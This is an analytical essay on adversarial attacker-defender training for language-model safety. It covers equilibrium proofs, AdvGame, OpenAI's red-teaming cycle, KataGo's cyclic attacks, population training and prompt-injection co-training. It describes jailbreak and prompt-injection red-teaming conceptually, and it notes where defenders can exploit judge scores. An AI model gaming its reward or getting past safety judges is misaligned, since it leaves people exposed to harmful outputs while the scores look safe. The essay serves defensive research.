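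The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt y₀. An attacker that sent only y₀ would hold the defender's average reward to −1. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the attacker's existing strategy must already hold the defender to −1. But the defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium condition. Therefore, no such prompt exists.

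This proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. For example, suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, for which the best available answer is a refusal worth 0, and the defender always refuses. On prompt B, the defender would give a harmful answer (−1) half the time and an excellent one (+1) half the time. Its average on B is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to B. The defender gains nothing by improving on B either, because B never comes up. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's answers to B would be harmful.

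### Why MAGIC treats the game as sequential

Wen and colleagues close this gap by using the fact that the defender sees the prompt before it answers. They require the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender in the example doesn't meet this requirement, because it could earn 1 on prompt B by always giving the excellent answer.

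Their theorem assumes that every prompt has at least one safe reply with a reward of zero or more. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender has any chance of giving is then safe. To see why, let M(y) be the highest reward for any reply to prompt y. M(y) is at least 0 because a safe reply is available. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that earned less than M(y), it could raise its average reward by giving the best reply instead, so it wouldn't be at equilibrium. Every reply it gives must therefore earn M(y).

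The stronger guarantee comes mostly from a stronger definition. The proof doesn't involve the attacker; it shows that a defender that answers every prompt as well as possible is safe, however it was trained. In practice, the attacker helps by finding prompts on which the defender isn't yet giving its best reply. The defender gets no direct training on prompts the attacker never sends, so its safety on those depends on how well it generalises.

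### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say so, and Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for large language models. Both groups rely on experiments instead. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the share of exchanges in which the defender avoided harm levelled off near 100%. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests, and concluded that the game gradually settled.

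A flat curve is weak evidence of equilibrium, because the curve also flattens when the attacker stops finding new attacks. At a real equilibrium, no other attacker could do better against the defender, so the natural check is to train a fresh adaptive attacker against the finished defender and see whether it does better. Liu and colleagues also stopped training after 200 steps, and a typical experiment took two to four hours on four GPUs, which is little time to exhaust the possible attacks on a language model.

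In the optimists' favour, coming close to equilibrium would be almost as good as reaching it. Suppose neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy. The defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so its current average is at least −ε. Switching to the defender's worst prompt lowers that by at most another ε, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y,\pi_D(y))\big]\ \ge\ -2\varepsilon\quad\text{for every prompt }y$$

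With ε = 0.05, the average reward on even the worst prompt is at least −0.1. If safe replies to that prompt are worth 0, at most 10% of the defender's replies to it are harmful. If safe replies are worth more, they can offset a larger share of harmful ones, as with prompt B. But ε has to cover every possible attacker, while a training run only measures what one attacker has gained.

### Can the attacker reach every input?

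Liu and colleagues' proof assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. Attackers trained in practice have a much narrower range. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker's exploration depends heavily on the examples it learned from before the loop began and on the capacity of the underlying model. Wallace and colleagues usually let their attacker change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. This is a sensible model of an outsider, but a defender trained this way has no guarantee against someone who controls more.

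Liu and colleagues respond by narrowing the claim. They allow only attackers that follow the output format and can still write harmless prompts, and only defenders that do not refuse harmless requests. They hold that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game, and that the training penalties approximate the restrictions. However, the proof uses an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything, and the restrictions appear to rule out both. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace the one that refuses everything, but the proof would then have to assume that a defender can always recognise a harmful request.

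### Is there always a safe answer, and does the judge recognise it?

For a chatbot, the assumption that a safe answer exists is fairly mild, since the model can nearly always refuse. But the theorem guarantees little about usefulness, because a defender that refused every request would be perfectly safe by this standard. Like Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues discourage this in training by making half of their 26,000 starting requests harmless.

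Some prompts may have no answer that is both safe and useful. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the AdvGame paper, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) derive an ideal defender that is given the original request and whether it was harmful. The real defender receives only the attacker's version and has to infer the rest. If a harmful request and a harmless one can lead to the same wording, a defender that receives only that wording cannot handle both correctly.

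The assumption about the judge is the most demanding. Both theorems define a safe answer as one whose reward is not negative. In Liu and colleagues' system, the judge labels the attacker's prompt as harmful or harmless, and the defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing only harmful prompts. Suppose each reward is worth plus or minus 1, and a disguise gets a harmful prompt labelled harmless. A harmful answer then earns −1 for the harm and +1 for not refusing, a total of 0. A refusal earns +1 for being harmless and −1 for refusing, which is also 0. The defender has no reason to prefer the refusal, and a reward of zero no longer means that the answer is safe. Liu and colleagues penalise the attacker when its rewriting changes the label, which discourages such disguises without ruling them out. Wen and colleagues avoid this particular problem by basing the refusal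 reward on the original request.

Liu and colleagues also have evidence that their gains aren't specific to one judge. They trained one defender with the safety classifier WildGuard and another with Qwen3Guard. The second did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, even though the evaluation used WildGuard wherever it needed a classifier. They also measured improvements under adaptive attacks using separate judges. These results are good evidence against overfitting to one judge, but they can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share. Some tasks don't need such a judge because a program can check the defender's responses. For direct prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues use rules that can be checked this way, such as never revealing a PIN.

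### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues accept the idea of a contest but think a zero-sum reward lets the attacker win too easily. They want the defender to help with harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, and a gibberish response always counts as a failure. The attacker could therefore earn reward just by making the defender produce gibberish, and the defender would get little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

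Their solution is to give the attacker a specific goal for each kind of request:

| Request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal, zero-sum | Attacker's goal, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Any poor deflection, including gibberish | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Help | Any unhelpful reply, including gibberish | Get the defender to deflect |

In AdvGame, the attacker succeeds by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The attacker no longer gets a reward when the defender responds with gibberish, because gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection.

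The other change is in the judging. Language models are poor at giving a reply an accurate score but better at choosing between two replies, so AdvGame's judge only makes comparisons. The method assumes that each reply y has an underlying reward R(y) which the judge never has to state, and that the chance of y beating y′ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

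Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

For each request, the attacker writes two versions, and a separate check disqualifies any version that changes the request's meaning. The defender answers each remaining version twice, and the judge picks the better answer to each. To compare the two attacks, the judge then looks only at these winning answers. The attacker thus trains against a defender slightly better than the current one. Training makes winners more likely and losers less likely, relative to the original model π_ref. Let q(y) be the probability of an answer y under the current defender divided by its probability under π_ref. For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l to the same prompt, the defender's loss is

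$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right)$$

When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score replies one at a time instead, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, even though the rewards recorded during that run had looked better. Those rewards came from a different judge and aren't strictly comparable, but this combination is what one would expect if the models had learned to exploit the scores.

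AdvGame also has an equilibrium, which Paulus and colleagues show is unique if each model can set the probability of every output separately. A neural network can't do this because all its outputs depend on the same weights. To make training more stable, Paulus and colleagues generate attacks and answers using a running average of each model's recent weights. The idea comes from an algorithm proven to converge in the simpler case where the probabilities can be set separately. Without the averaging, the HarmBench figure was 19.9%.

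The equilibrium doesn't come with a safety guarantee, because both models pay a penalty for drifting from their original versions. The ideal defender is a reweighted copy of the original model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The weight β of the penalty is 0.1. If a harmful reply scores 1 lower than a safe one, its odds relative to the safe reply fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, but if the gap is 0.2, the factor is only about 7. Every reply the original model could give remains possible, and harmful replies that the judge scores only slightly lower may remain common. Liu and colleagues' training includes a similar but smaller penalty, which their theorem leaves out.

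### OpenAI's self-improving cycle

OpenAI makes a case for escalation that doesn't rely on an equilibrium. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) already described using automated red teaming with reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent before outsiders could exploit them. Wallace and colleagues extend this into a cycle across model generations, which they call a flywheel. A more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then exposes failures that help make the next model more robust. Developers can also build each new attacker on a newer model, so it benefits from general progress in AI. GPT-Red, for example, started from GPT-5.5.

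This claim is more modest than a guarantee of safety against every prompt. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" and hope that continued training will keep pace with more capable adversaries. That only requires each generation of defenders to be harder to attack than the last, including for attackers who were not part of the training.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a stronger defender makes a better training partner, which is true only while the attacker still wins occasionally. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against many defenders at once, which reduces the risk that one very strong defender cuts off all its reward. They also often show the attacker how probable the defender's words were, which can reveal that a failed attack came close.

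The cycle is also slower than the one in the theorems. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red could not adapt to GPT-5.6's new defences during that training, and the next attacker has to do so instead.

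## The case that defenders only learn to beat the attackers they met

OpenAI's cycle leaves a gap between generations, during which a released model faces attackers it did not train against. Sceptics think this gap matters more than anything that happens in the training loop. Training lowers the success rate of the attackers that take part in it, but a real attacker arrives after the developer has fixed the defender's weights, tries attacks on the finished model and keeps whatever works. Nasr and colleagues titled their paper *The Attacker Moves Second* to make this point.

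Wen and colleagues describe a game in which the defender moves second, because within a single exchange it sees the prompt before it answers. This doesn't contradict the title, which refers to a different kind of move. The defender's weights already determine how likely it is to give each possible answer to each possible prompt, so an attacker with enough attempts can search for a prompt that gets a bad answer.

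Let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. The order of moves matters because

$$\max_a\,\min_d\, s(a,d)\ \le\ \min_d\,\max_a\, s(a,d)$$

When a defender trains against a frozen attacker, it only has to find the best defence against that one attack. An attack success rate of zero at the end of this phase shows only that a defence against that attack exists. Once the model is released, its defence is fixed and attackers can choose the best attack against it, so their success rate can be much higher.

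### Three attacks and three defences

Suppose there are three attacks and the defender can learn three defences. Each defence stops two of the attacks completely and misses the third:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Defence 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Defence 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The defender starts with defence 1. The attacker trains against it and finds attack A, the defender learns to stop A by switching to defence 2, and so on:

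| Round | Attack found | Its success before the update | Defender switches to | Its success after the update | Worst case after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100% | Defence 2 | 0% | 100% (attack B) |
| 2 | B | 100% | Defence 3 | 0% | 100% (attack C) |
| 3 | C | 100% | Defence 1 | 0% | 100% (attack A) |

At every point in this run, one of the three attacks works, and after three rounds the defender is back where it started. A log of the run would still look excellent, because every update cuts the current attacker's success from 100% to 0%. The left-hand side of the inequality is 0% and the right-hand side is 100%.

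The defender could do better by picking one of the three defences at random for each request. Any attack would then succeed a third of the time. If the attacker picks at random too, the two sides are at the game's Nash equilibrium. The loop's defences, averaged over the three rounds, are this same mixture, but a developer would normally release only the last one. The mixture isn't very safe either, because an attacker who makes ten attempts, each against a new random defence, gets through at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, about 98%.

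The example depends on no single defence stopping all three attacks. If a fourth defence does, the worst case can fall to 0%, although the loop may take a while to find that defence. Defences 2, 3 and 4 all score perfectly against attack A, so training on A alone doesn't favour defence 4. If the loop picks one of the three at random each round, there is a 13% chance that it won't have picked defence 4 after five rounds. And if defence 4 refuses slightly more harmless requests than the others, training on only the current attack will never select it. Training on all three attacks at once would favour defence 4, unless it refused too many harmless requests. This is one reason to keep old attacks in the loop.

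Refusing every request would stop all jailbreaks, but a useful defender can't do that. A large network can probably hold fixes for many attacks at once, though, so the defender may not have to give up one fix to learn another. Its worst-case performance would then improve over time, provided the attacker eventually ran out of new attacks.

### What went wrong in competitive co-evolution

Researchers ran into these problems long before language models, in competitive co-evolution. This method pits two populations of programs or simulated robots against each other, and the individuals that do well reproduce. Miconi and Channon recount in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that many researchers hoped for an arms race in which each side's improvements would force the other to improve, but that the results often contradicted any reasonable idea of long-term progress.

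*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) lists four ways such a race can go, which the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described in 1979. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum at the other's expense. Both may get stuck at a local optimum, or they may keep abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies. The early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in this cycle. The robots made real progress at first, but then they improved against their current opponents while getting worse against strategies that the opponents later took up again.

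Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used deliberately simple number games to study why this happens. One cause is intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population in such a game can cycle through the same strategies even though every step looks like an improvement. They distinguish a player's perceived performance, against the opponents it meets, from its performance by an outside measure. In the example above, the perceived success rate after each update is 0% and the outside measure is 100%.

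Watson and Pollack also found that a game can fail in this way without intransitivity, just because strategies have several dimensions. Suppose a defender can block two kinds of attack, and the current attacker uses only one of them. Training then rewards the defender only for blocking that kind, and its ability to block the other can fade without lowering its reward.

To detect whether defenders have only learned to beat the attackers they met, co-evolution researchers distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against earlier ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a way to check for historical progress by plotting how each generation does against its opponents' ancestors. For language models, the co-trained attacker's success rate measures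 local progress, and retesting the defender on stored attacks measures historical progress.

Nobody can test a defender against every possible opponent, so *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* estimates global progress with opponents from separate training runs. Those opponents have never adapted to the agent under test, so they are more like held-out attacks than a fresh adaptive attacker.

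Another failure occurs when one side becomes too strong. Miconi and Channon saw this in their algorithm, which removed an individual once it had lost a fixed number of contests. One population found a fairly effective method early on, which spread until every member could beat every opponent. Because all members of the other population now lost every time, the results no longer showed which of them were better, and that population's evolution became random drift. Miconi and Channon solved this by comparing two members of the same population against the same opponent, using graded scores that ranked a narrow defeat above a heavy one. Graded rewards help GRPO in the same way, by distinguishing between attempts that all fail.

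The two sides can also settle at a mediocre level. Ficici and Pollack described this risk in 1998, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites them on how hard it is to avoid both one side collapsing and a stable state in which neither side innovates. For a language model, this might happen if the attacker earned a modest reward from attacks that draw mildly harmful replies, and every small change to those attacks earned less. The defender might be equally stuck if every small change that blocked the attacks lost more reward on harmless requests than it gained. Training would be stable, but a different attacker could still do far better.

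None of these outcomes is inevitable. The 2025 study compared four algorithms that use a broader range of opponents, on a task in which one robot chases another. All four made global progress in the long run.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The longest-running test of the sceptics' argument comes from the board game Go. The experiments ran from 2022 to 2024, so their figures apply to the programs of those years.

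Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible future moves. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

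Self-play resembles an escalation loop because each improvement also produces a stronger opponent, so it might be expected to expose and correct KataGo's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training attackers against a frozen copy of the program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

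The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. But a new attacker they trained against the patched program found an unrelated weakness.

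The cyclic attack exploits this second weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Most amateurs can beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans, so strength in Go is intransitive too.

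From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. That result is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 6%, but the defence had clearly worked against this attacker. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still captured ring-shaped groups, but in a slightly different way.

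KataGo's developers kept training it and added new cyclic positions as online players found them. The share of training games that started from special positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked two later versions with retrained attackers. The last column of the table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute KataGo's training had used by then.

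| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The attackers' win rate at 4,096 visits rises from 47% to 75% over the three defended versions of KataGo, so a year and a half of training on cyclic positions had not removed the weakness. The rise doesn't mean that the defence made KataGo easier to beat, because the researchers used a different attacker each time.

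Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack. They trained another attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, which encouraged it to explore. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, where a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched more. The defence had concentrated on ring-shaped groups, so it offered no particular protection against this new attack.

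### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent is a small share of training games, and a list of known positions can't adapt as a live attacker can. Tseng and colleagues therefore built an escalation loop that started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and trained each side in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against the frozen new defender until it won most games at a set amount of search or its compute budget ran out.

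At 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, though rarely all of them. Tseng and colleagues also matched every attacker with every defender, much as Cliff and Miller had proposed, and found no cycling. With at least 16 visits, a defender could typically beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one.

The ninth defender could still be beaten, both by the attacker from the ninth round and by two fresh attackers that had never met the earlier defenders:

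| Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 |
| Ninth attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 |
| Fresh, from an early non-cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 1,401 |
| Fresh, from an early non-cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 1,401 |
| Fresh, from the original cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% | 2,434 |

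The loop did provide some protection. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against undefended KataGo, while the first fresh attacker won only 4% against the ninth defender. The second fresh attacker also failed when the defender searched a lot. But the loop's own ninth attacker, which had several times as much training, won most of its games at 4,096 visits, so testing only the fresh attackers at high search would have made the defender look nearly safe when it was not.

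Some earlier rounds similarly made the defenders look stronger than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the defenders they trained on, but the ninth attacker then beat those defenders too, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

Training against attackers also made the defender weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo from June 2022 won 66% of games against the ninth defender when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk by including far more games against attackers in training than KataGo's developers did.

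This failure has a different cause from the one in the three-attack example, because Go has an easy defence against all these cyclic attacks. KataGo's ring surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones, which an amateur would capture before the ring was in danger. The attackers in the loop varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human. The networks learned to handle each variation without learning the general principle.

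Losing to new attacks is a harder problem than forgetting old ones. A developer can prevent forgetting by continuing to train on old attacks, and the defender's training data in this experiment still included games from every earlier round. The ninth defender could beat the first eight attackers but still lost to new variations on the same idea.

Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring regions of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that faces only opponents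 that play as it does may never explore the positions it misjudges.

### Do later attacks cost more?

Optimists can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack if finding the next one takes too much compute. Both Go studies give this some support. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that retraining their attacker took more compute for each percentage point of win rate than the original attack had, and thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo infeasible to exploit. In the nine-round experiment, the first fresh attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, but reaching 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, and at 4,096 visits its training stalled. The original attacker had quickly extended its success to high levels of search.

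The results for KataGo's own later versions are less encouraging. Tseng and colleagues trained attackers against the December 2023 and May 2024 versions, starting both from the same earlier attacker. Excluding the compute used to train that earlier attacker, the first took about 1,100 GPU-days and the second only about 290, yet the second had the higher win rate. The researchers used different training schedules, so this is not a clean measure of difficulty, but it gives no sign that the later version was harder to attack. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between those two versions, nearly all on ordinary games.

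The usual comparison, an attacker's compute as a share of the defender's, can also make attacks seem to need less compute than they do. The first fresh attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the ninth defender's 28,296. But most of the defender's compute went into ordinary training before the loop began. Training after that point, including the loop's attackers, used about 6,600 GPU-days, and the fresh attacker used 21% as much.

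Even steadily rising costs may not be enough, because a developer who runs the loop has to pay for every attack in the series, while an outsider pays only for the next one. Suppose each new attack costs g times as much to find as the last. After N rounds, the next attack costs this fraction of everything the developer has spent on finding attacks:

$$\frac{g^N(g-1)}{g^N-1}$$

For a loop of nine rounds, this gives:

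| Rise in cost per round | Cost of the tenth attack, as a share of the first nine combined |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% |

With more rounds, the fraction of the developer's total spending that an outsider needs approaches g − 1, where g is the factor by which the cost of an attack grows each round. If each attack costs 10% more than the last, the outsider will eventually need only about a tenth of what the developer has spent. The outsider would have to match the developer's spending only if costs roughly doubled every round.

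An outsider may not even need to find an attack, because they can copy one that someone else has found. A Go expert on Wang and Gleave's team learned the cyclic attack from game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Training against a known attack takes little compute, which gives the defender an advantage. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers could find ways to produce varied attacks with less compute.

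Wang, Gleave and colleagues also argue that Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness. An attacker has few legal moves to choose from, the defender's average play is far better than any human's, and playing safely against attackers doesn't inherently conflict with playing well. A chatbot, by contrast, faces almost unlimited text and has to remain helpful. But they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A language model has also read about many kinds of deception, which might help it recognise two variations of an attack as the same trick, while KataGo's network has learned only from Go.

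The attackers in the nine-round loop also varied little. The loop trained one attacker at a time, each starting from the one before, and all nine used some form of the cyclic attack. The experiment is good evidence against a loop that keeps refining one kind of attack, but it doesn't show how a defender would do after training against many different kinds.

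## The case that it works under certain conditions

Researchers in the third camp blame failures like the Go loop's on how the loop was built, and still expect a well-built one to work. In a well-built loop, the defender trains against many different attackers and continues to train against old ones, the attacks are hard but possible to defend against, and the judge scores them correctly.

This view is harder to refute than the other two, since its supporters can blame any failure on an unmet condition. It helps only developers who can check the conditions in advance and know roughly how much each one contributes. Most of the evidence on these contributions comes from small games.

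### Averaging over past attackers

Take the earlier example, in which each of three defences stops two attacks and misses the third. A defender that answers only the latest attack always leaves another attack with a 100% success rate. Now suppose that each side responds to the average of everything the other side has done so far. Game theorists call this fictitious play. If ties go to the least-used option, the defences still come up in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but the mix of all defences so far becomes steadily harder to attack:

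| Defences in the mix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best attack | 100% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 34% |

The mix approaches one third each of the three defences, and the worst case falls from 100% to one third. After n defences, the worst case is at most 2/(3n) above one third.

However, only the mix of stored defenders improves, so the developer would have to release the mix and not just the newest defender. One way is to train a single model to behave like the average of the stored defenders.

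### Response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one case of a more general method, policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a training run that finds a good response to a given mix of opponents. If a₁ to a_K are the stored attackers, σ_k is the weight on attacker k, and s is the success rate, the new defender d should minimise

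$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k\,s(a_k,d)$$

The attacker does the same against stored defenders. The developer adds both new models to the store, plays them against every stored opponent to fill in a table of results, and uses the table to set the next weights. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the plain loop, and equal weights of 1/K give fictitious play. An older method called double oracle takes its weights from the Nash equilibrium of the table.

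Double oracle solves the three-attack example exactly, but it takes an uneven path. Each row below shows the table after one or both sides have added their best response:

| Attacks in table | Defences in table | Equilibrium mix of defences | Worst case in table | Worst case over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Defence 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 1, 2 | Defence 2 | 0% | 100% |
| A, B | 1, 2 | Half each | 50% | 50% |
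| A, B | 1, 2, 3 | Defence 3 | 0% | 100% |
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | A third each | 33% | 33% |

The defender looks perfect in the second and fourth rows, but those are the rows where an attack outside the table would always succeed. Double oracle always reaches equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to list every strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves equally. Nobody can list every attack on a language model, and a training run finds only an approximate best response.

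Lanctot and colleagues argue that fictitious play weights stored opponents without regard to how good they are, so it can keep producing the same response. They also argue that double oracle prepares a player only for situations that arise at equilibrium. As a compromise, they compute weights from the results but guarantee every policy a minimum share. In their poker experiments, play came closest to equilibrium when they reserved 40% of the weight for these minimum shares, which guarantees each of ten policies at least 4%.

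Researchers tested the method in Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a light beam. When players that had learned side by side were paired with players from other, identical training runs, they lost 34.2% of their reward on the smallest map and 71.7% on the largest. A faster approximation of response oracles cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In a different game, where players collected apples and had little need to react to each other, even players that had learned side by side lost hardly any reward.

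The results were worse in the poker game, which was a harder test because it was small enough to calculate what a perfect opponent could gain. That gain fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and a version of fictitious play eventually did better.

### How much a larger population helps

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the more demanding test of training new attackers against players that had finished training. In earlier work, a player that trained against one already-trained attacker learned to resist it but remained vulnerable to a new attacker trained the same way. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the player had faced too little variety in its opponents.

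The researchers used two small games, Laser Tag and Simple Push. In Laser Tag, players lose a point when they are hit. In Simple Push, two players move around two landmarks, and only one player knows which landmark is the real target. The standard attack didn't work in Simple Push until the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore the channel, but it could confuse real players.

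The researchers trained the player they wanted to protect against n opponents that had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against a frozen copy of the player, then the player trained against all the frozen opponents, and so on until each had trained for 25 million steps. The researchers then froze the player and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They trained five players per setting and three attackers per player, and measured robustness by how many steps an attacker needed before it outperformed the player.

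In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a player trained by ordinary self-play. Training the player against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally raised this number, almost doubling it with 80, though the results were noisy and each increase helped less than the one before. In Simple Push, attackers needed at least as many steps as the player had trained for, but training against 16 opponents protected the player no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a few high-level strategies.

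The protection only delayed attackers, which beat the population-trained players in both games once they had trained enough. In Laser Tag, attackers that kept training did better on average against these players than against the self-play ones, apparently because attacks on self-play players became unstable and got worse after about 20 million steps. A developer who looked only at the results after 50 million steps would have concluded that training with a population made the players easier to beat.

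The protection also required far more computation than the attack. Training one player and 80 opponents for 25 million steps each took about two billion steps, while the attack took fewer than 30 million, or 1.5% of that. Czempin and Gleave argue that developers can often tolerate this, because they can limit how often outsiders query the model and because more computation brings little benefit once ordinary self-play has converged. They also suggest that fewer opponents might be enough if training pushed them to differ from one another, which this experiment did not do.

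How far the result carries over to language models depends on why more opponents helped. Czempin and Gleave expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many situations can arise. That would be good news if the vast number of possible jailbreaks used only a few dozen tactics, but nobody knows whether they do. They also tested only one attack method, and a better one might have beaten the protected players sooner.

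### Keeping old opponents in the pool

Building a population by storing earlier versions of the opponent takes much less compute than training 80 separate opponents. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, used such a pool in a simulated computer network. The attacker tried to reach a critical component, and the defender could patch weaknesses or improve its chances of detecting the intrusion. Every 50 training iterations, they added the current attacker and defender to the pool, and each side drew its opponent from the pool with probability 0.5.

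Hammar and Stadler ran 10,000 iterations in each of three versions of the network. In the two with strong initial defences, play settled after about 1,000 iterations. In the third, which started with weak defences everywhere, the attacker's win rate swung more and more widely. They concluded that each side was still overfitting to the other's latest changes and that the pool wasn't enough to prevent it. All their self-play runs used the pool, so the results don't show how much it helped in the two stable cases.

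The strategies fit the theory better. Defenders that trained against a fixed attacker mostly learned one response to each situation. When both sides learned, the defenders spread their choices over several actions, as in the equal mix of three defences, because an adaptive attacker can exploit a predictable defender.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tried pools with language-model agents that face prompt injections. Their attacker can plant text several times during one task and revise it after seeing how the agent reacts. Without stored opponents, co-training left an attack success rate of 28.1%, and with pools on both sides it left 25.8%. In a separate comparison, they measured how often the agent finished its task without being hijacked:

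| Who trained against stored opponents | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.7% |
| Defender only | 52.2% |
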